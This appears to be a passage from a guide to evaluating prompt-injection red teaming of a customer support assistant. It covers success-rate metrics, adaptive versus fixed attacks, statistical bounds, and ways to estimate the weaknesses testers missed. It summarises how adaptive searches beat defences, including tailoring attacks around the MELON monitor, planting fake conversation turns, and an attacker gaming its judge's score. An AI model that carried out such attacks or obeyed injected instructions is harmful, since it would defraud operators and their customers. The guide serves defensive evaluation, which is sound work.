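"Attack success rate" can mean either the share of all attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each, the first rate is 1% and the second is 100%.

Measured success rates depend on how many attempts are allowed. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of Damianakis and Psounis's scenarios with one attempt each and 84.1% with 41. Giving tools the same number of attempts isn't always a fair comparison. Counting training, one attempt by the rival tool PIMiner used about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI, so Damianakis and Psounis gave the tools equal computing budgets instead.

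**Choice of tasks.** At equal cost, Climbing the Hill broke 96.9% of the scenarios in three of the benchmark's four groups and 75.2% in the fourth. A model can also look resistant because it isn't capable of doing what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this by giving the model the attacker's goal as an ordinary request 50 times and counting the scenarios in which it succeeded at least once. Sending the support assistant a few valid refund requests before the attacks provides the same check.

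A red team's success rate can depend on who is attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports a contest in which people attacked the same scenario with and without a filter called PromptGuard. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without the filter and 23.8% worked with it. PromptGuard only blocks suspicious text, so it is unlikely to have made the model easier to fool. More likely, different people made the attempts, or they had practised. The paper warns that contestants vary widely in skill and that some submit the same thing repeatedly.

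When successes are rare, most of the successes that even a good automated judge reports can be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts really succeed. A judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 3% of the failures will report 18 real successes and about 29 false ones. The reported success rate will be 4.7%, more than twice the true 2%.

An automated attacker makes this worse because it can learn to raise the judge's score without breaking the defence. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacker had to make a model write a chosen phrase, and the score depended on how likely the model was to write it. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score without showing whether the defence worked. The researchers therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand. For refunds, the operator can avoid this problem by counting payments in the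 test payment system. Misleading answers can't be counted this way, so a person should read a sample of the replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

A useful report gives these conditions along with the rate, as in "Three testers with the system map made up to 50 attempts at each of 20 refund scenarios. They got a wrongful payment in four scenarios, according to the payment system's records."

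### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test replays stored attacks, while an adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt to change the next. Adaptive attacks can break far more scenarios. In the following table, every adaptive attack is an automated search that repeatedly rewrote its text, and a scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeded.

| Model and defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Attempts per scenario | Source |
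|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, nothing added | 0% | 75% | Up to 800 | *The Attacker Moves Second* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 28% | 99% | Up to 800 | *The Attacker Moves Second* |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | Up to 800 | *The Attacker Moves Second* |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD training | 0.5% | 30% | Up to 248 | He and colleagues |
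| Qwen3.6-27B with PIPETTE training | 0.5% | 5% | Up to 248 | He and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, nothing added | 4.1% | 6.2% | Up to 601 | Damianakis and Psounis |

The GPT-5 Mini row shows the risk of relying on a stored test set. The stored attack never worked, but the search eventually broke three-quarters of the scenarios, and half of those took 58 attempts or fewer. The two Qwen rows have the same score against fixed attacks, so a buyer who saw only that column would think the two kinds of training were equally good.

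Part of the rise in the Qwen rows comes from the choice of tasks. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 tasks but the adaptive attacks on only the 40 hard tasks, because attacking all 420 adaptively could have taken more than 200,000 runs for each defence.

The attacker's strength also matters. He and colleagues also tested a smaller model with the same MetaSecAlign training, and their search broke only 12.5% of the tasks, compared with 96% in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The smaller target is one reason for the gap, because their search broke only 17.5% of the tasks even when the model lacked that training. But the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* also had three times as many attempts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, while He and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters.

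For the same reason, the low figure for Haiku 5.5 partly reflects how strong the attacker was. A mid-sized open model wrote the attacks, which succeeded in six of 97 scenarios (6.2%), compared with four for the stored attack. Haiku 5.5 evidently resists attacks much better than the models of 2025, but a stronger attacker might still succeed more often.

Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker. The MELON defence runs the model a second time, asking it only to summarise the material it has read, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without information about how it worked. With that information, the search produced instructions that applied only if the model wasn't summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

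People still found attacks that the search missed. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search broke 69% with up to 800 attempts, while the contestants together broke all 29. That comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario while the search had one run. Three contestants tried every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

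An adaptive search can also miss a weakness by spreading its attempts across too many techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, planting fake turns of conversation. A firm that tests the support assistant should therefore spend some of its time testing one promising technique in depth.

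### What 300 failures show

The firm's 300 failed attempts to cross between tenants do not prove that the chance of success is zero. They do limit how high it can plausibly be. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

If the true success rate were above 1%, 300 attempts would all fail less than one time in twenty. When every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

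A 1% chance may sound small, but an attacker can try again for the price of an email. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So despite the firm's result, a stranger who sends 100 emails could still have a 63% chance of breaking the service. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 failed attacks in a row, which would cost about $60 in model calls at the earlier hypothetical price of two cents each.

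Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts at the same technique are not independent. Suppose the firm's 300 attempts were 30 wordings of each of ten techniques, and that a technique works either in nearly any wording or in none. The firm has then effectively made only ten independent attempts. The same formula with 10 in place of 300 gives an upper limit of about 26%, so about a quarter of the techniques attackers might choose could still work.

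The attempts must also resemble what a real attacker would send, and an attacker who learns from failures won't have the same 1% chance with every email. The limit doesn't apply to a new model version or a changed search filter. The operator can say that this version withstood 300 attempts of a stated kind, and should list the techniques beside the number.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

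If two teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate the total number of weaknesses. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose the operator's own staff attacked the same copy of the support assistant that month and found 18 weaknesses. The firm found 12, and six were on both lists. The staff had therefore found half of the firm's 12. If they found half of everything, there are about 36 weaknesses. Chapman's formula adjusts this reasoning for small numbers, with *n₁* and *n₂* as the two teams' totals and *m* as the number they share:

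(*n₁* + 1)(*n₂* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (19 × 13) / 7 − 1 ≈ 34

The teams found 24 different weaknesses between them (18 + 12 − 6), which leaves an estimated ten or so unfound. This estimate is rough. Using a standard formula for the error, the 95% range for the total runs from the 24 already found to about 47, so there may be no others.

Chapman's formula relies on four assumptions:

- The service did not change between the two tests.
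- Neither team's findings influenced the other's.
- Within each team's test, every weakness was equally easy to find.
- Someone correctly decided which findings were the same.

The last of these is easy to get wrong. If the engineer decides that two of the six shared findings are different weaknesses, *m* drops to four and the estimate rises from 34 to 48.

The assumption that all weaknesses are equally hard to find is almost never true. Both teams find the easy ones, which increases the overlap, makes the teams look more thorough than they are, and makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, both teams miss the same area entirely. If neither team opened the attachment parser and it contained 20 more weaknesses, none of the three numbers in the formula would change, so the estimate would still be 34 even if the true total were 54.

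Damianakis and Psounis's results include blind spots of this kind. None of the successful attacks from the three rival tools, which different groups had built, encoded the instruction, switched language or wrapped the request in fiction. AutoPI succeeded with all three techniques against the same model. Three estimates based on the overlap between the rival tools would have missed these attacks.

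The formula can also greatly overestimate the number of unfound weaknesses. This happens if the operator's staff test the refund system and the firm tests the document search, because they will share few findings. The two teams should have the same scope and different backgrounds, and they shouldn't see each other's notes until both have finished. Even then, the estimate is best read as a minimum, so an estimate of zero doesn't show that the operator can stop testing.

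### The chance that the next technique is new

A different estimate needs only one team. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If the firm lists the technique behind each successful attack, the chance that the next success will use a technique not yet on the list is roughly the share of successes whose technique appears only once:

techniques seen once / successful attacks = 9 / 40 ≈ 22%

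If nine of the firm's 40 successes each used a technique that no other success used, about one in five further successes should use a new technique. The firm was still finding new techniques when the test ended, so it might be worth paying for a few more days. If only one of the 40 had used a unique technique, the estimate would be one in 40, and more days of the same work would probably repeat the same attacks.

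The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next success will come from the same testers using the same methods on the same service as the first 40. It also assumes consistent labels. Someone who files every forged message under "impersonation" will have fewer techniques seen once than someone who separates forged staff replies from forged system notices. If the firm scripts variations of one known trick and adds 60 successes, the estimate falls from 9/40 to 9/100 even though the testers are no closer to running out of techniques. Scripted variations should therefore stay out of the count.

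A low Good–Turing estimate shows only that these testers have stopped finding new techniques by this method. When Damianakis and Psounis kept reworking one strong opening attack, they found 20 successful techniques in the first 100 attempts and no more in the next 429. But working through the full list found 31 techniques against the same model. The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm a new technique might do, so the operator should still look at which losses the rare techniques led to.

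### Is red teaming security theater?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent exercises and the research literature and found significant open questions about what red teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but they say that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on security theater, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They also provide a list of questions to guide future exercises.

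*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different criticism, that current work focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. It treats red teaming as critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits a complex problem, and as only a small part of the tools a safe system needs. The support assistant's invented threats support this criticism, since several of the worst, such as the cache that mixes up tenants and the refund paid twice after a bank dispute, have nothing to do with the model.

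Practitioners have answered doubts about red teaming mainly with examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism about the efficacy of current AI red teaming efforts" and respond with their experience of testing more than 100 Microsoft products. Their cases show that testers found real flaws. The outdated video component, for example, is hard to dismiss as theater because its owners replaced it. But successes chosen by the team that achieved them can't show how much the testing missed.

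A better reply is to claim less for red teaming. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that evaluators should try as hard as possible to break it. On that view, a red team is useful for the flaws it finds, and a clean result is only as convincing as the effort behind it. The criticism by Feffer and colleagues then applies to press releases that call a product safe because experts attacked it, and much less to engineers who fix the flaws testers find.

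An operator can tell which of these it is paying for partly by whether any result could have delayed the launch. If the release date was fixed and nobody had set aside time for repairs, the exercise was theater, however skilled the testers were. Another sign is what the operator tells its customers. A bank that asks whether the support assistant has been through red teaming learns almost nothing useful from a truthful "yes". An honest answer gives the version tested, the date, what the testers could see, how many weaknesses they found, how many are still open and which parts of the service nobody attacked.

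### Better measures of a programme

Four measures are more informative about a red-teaming programme than a count of successful prompts. The case for them is based on reasoning, because there seems to be no published study of whether operators that score well on them later have fewer incidents. The figures are invented and cover one year.

| Measure | Result for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses that testers found | 7 of 10 |
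| Later incidents that the threat model had listed | 5 of 8 |
| Time to fix severe findings | Median of 6 days for the nine fixed; two still open after 80 days |
| Fixes that survived a retest | 11 of 12 against saved attacks; 8 of 12 against new ones |

**Planted weaknesses** give the operator a known set of faults to check the testers' findings against. Someone other than the testers puts the faults into a copy of the service, never the live one, and counts how many the testers report. Faults that the operator has already repaired are a good source. Each component should get at least one, including the parser, the cache and the logs. If both teams miss the fault in the parser, the operator has found a shared blind spot that the overlap between their findings could not have revealed.

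Ten planted faults is a small sample, and finding seven is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. If the firm is the team that found seven of the ten, it appears to find 70% of weaknesses, but Chapman's estimate of 34 real weaknesses implies that it found only about 35% of them, and 34 is probably too low.

**Later incidents** are the most direct test of a threat model, because a threat model is a forecast. After each incident, someone who didn't write the threat model checks whether the last version dated before the incident predicted it. An entry should count as a prediction only if it names the affected component and the resulting loss. Otherwise, "a customer could misuse the assistant" would count as predicting almost any incident. A team could also raise its score by listing hundreds of unlikely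 threats, so the number of entries should be reported with the score.

It helps to separate the reasons for failure. Suppose the operator had tested for two of the five incidents listed in the support assistant's threat model but not for the other three. The three untested incidents point to a problem with priorities or staffing. The three incidents missing from the threat model point to a problem with how the team looks for risks, and the team should ask which of its methods could have found them. Eight incidents are too few to show a trend. The count also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, so it may rise just because the operator has started reading its logs.

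**Time to fix** should run from the day someone confirms a finding to the day the repair is working on the live service. A common mistake is to count only closed findings, which can make repairs look faster than they are. The operator's median of six days leaves out two severe findings that have been open for 80 days. These may be the hardest to repair because they are flaws in the basic design, so they may also be the most important.

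Counting the **fixes that survive a retest** requires two kinds of retest. The first replays the saved attacks to check that the repair does what its author intended. In the second, a tester attacks the repair itself. The support assistant's order-date check stopped every saved email but not the exchanged coat, so it would count among the 11 fixes that passed the first retest but not among the eight that passed the second.

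The retest should also include honest requests, because the easiest way to block attacks is to make the system do less. When He and colleagues trained Llama-8B by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adding a filter called PIGuard to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of tasks it completed from 74% to 39%. The operator should record a repair to the support assistant as failed if the assistant then blocks every forged refund but also denies refunds to customers who returned their coats on time.
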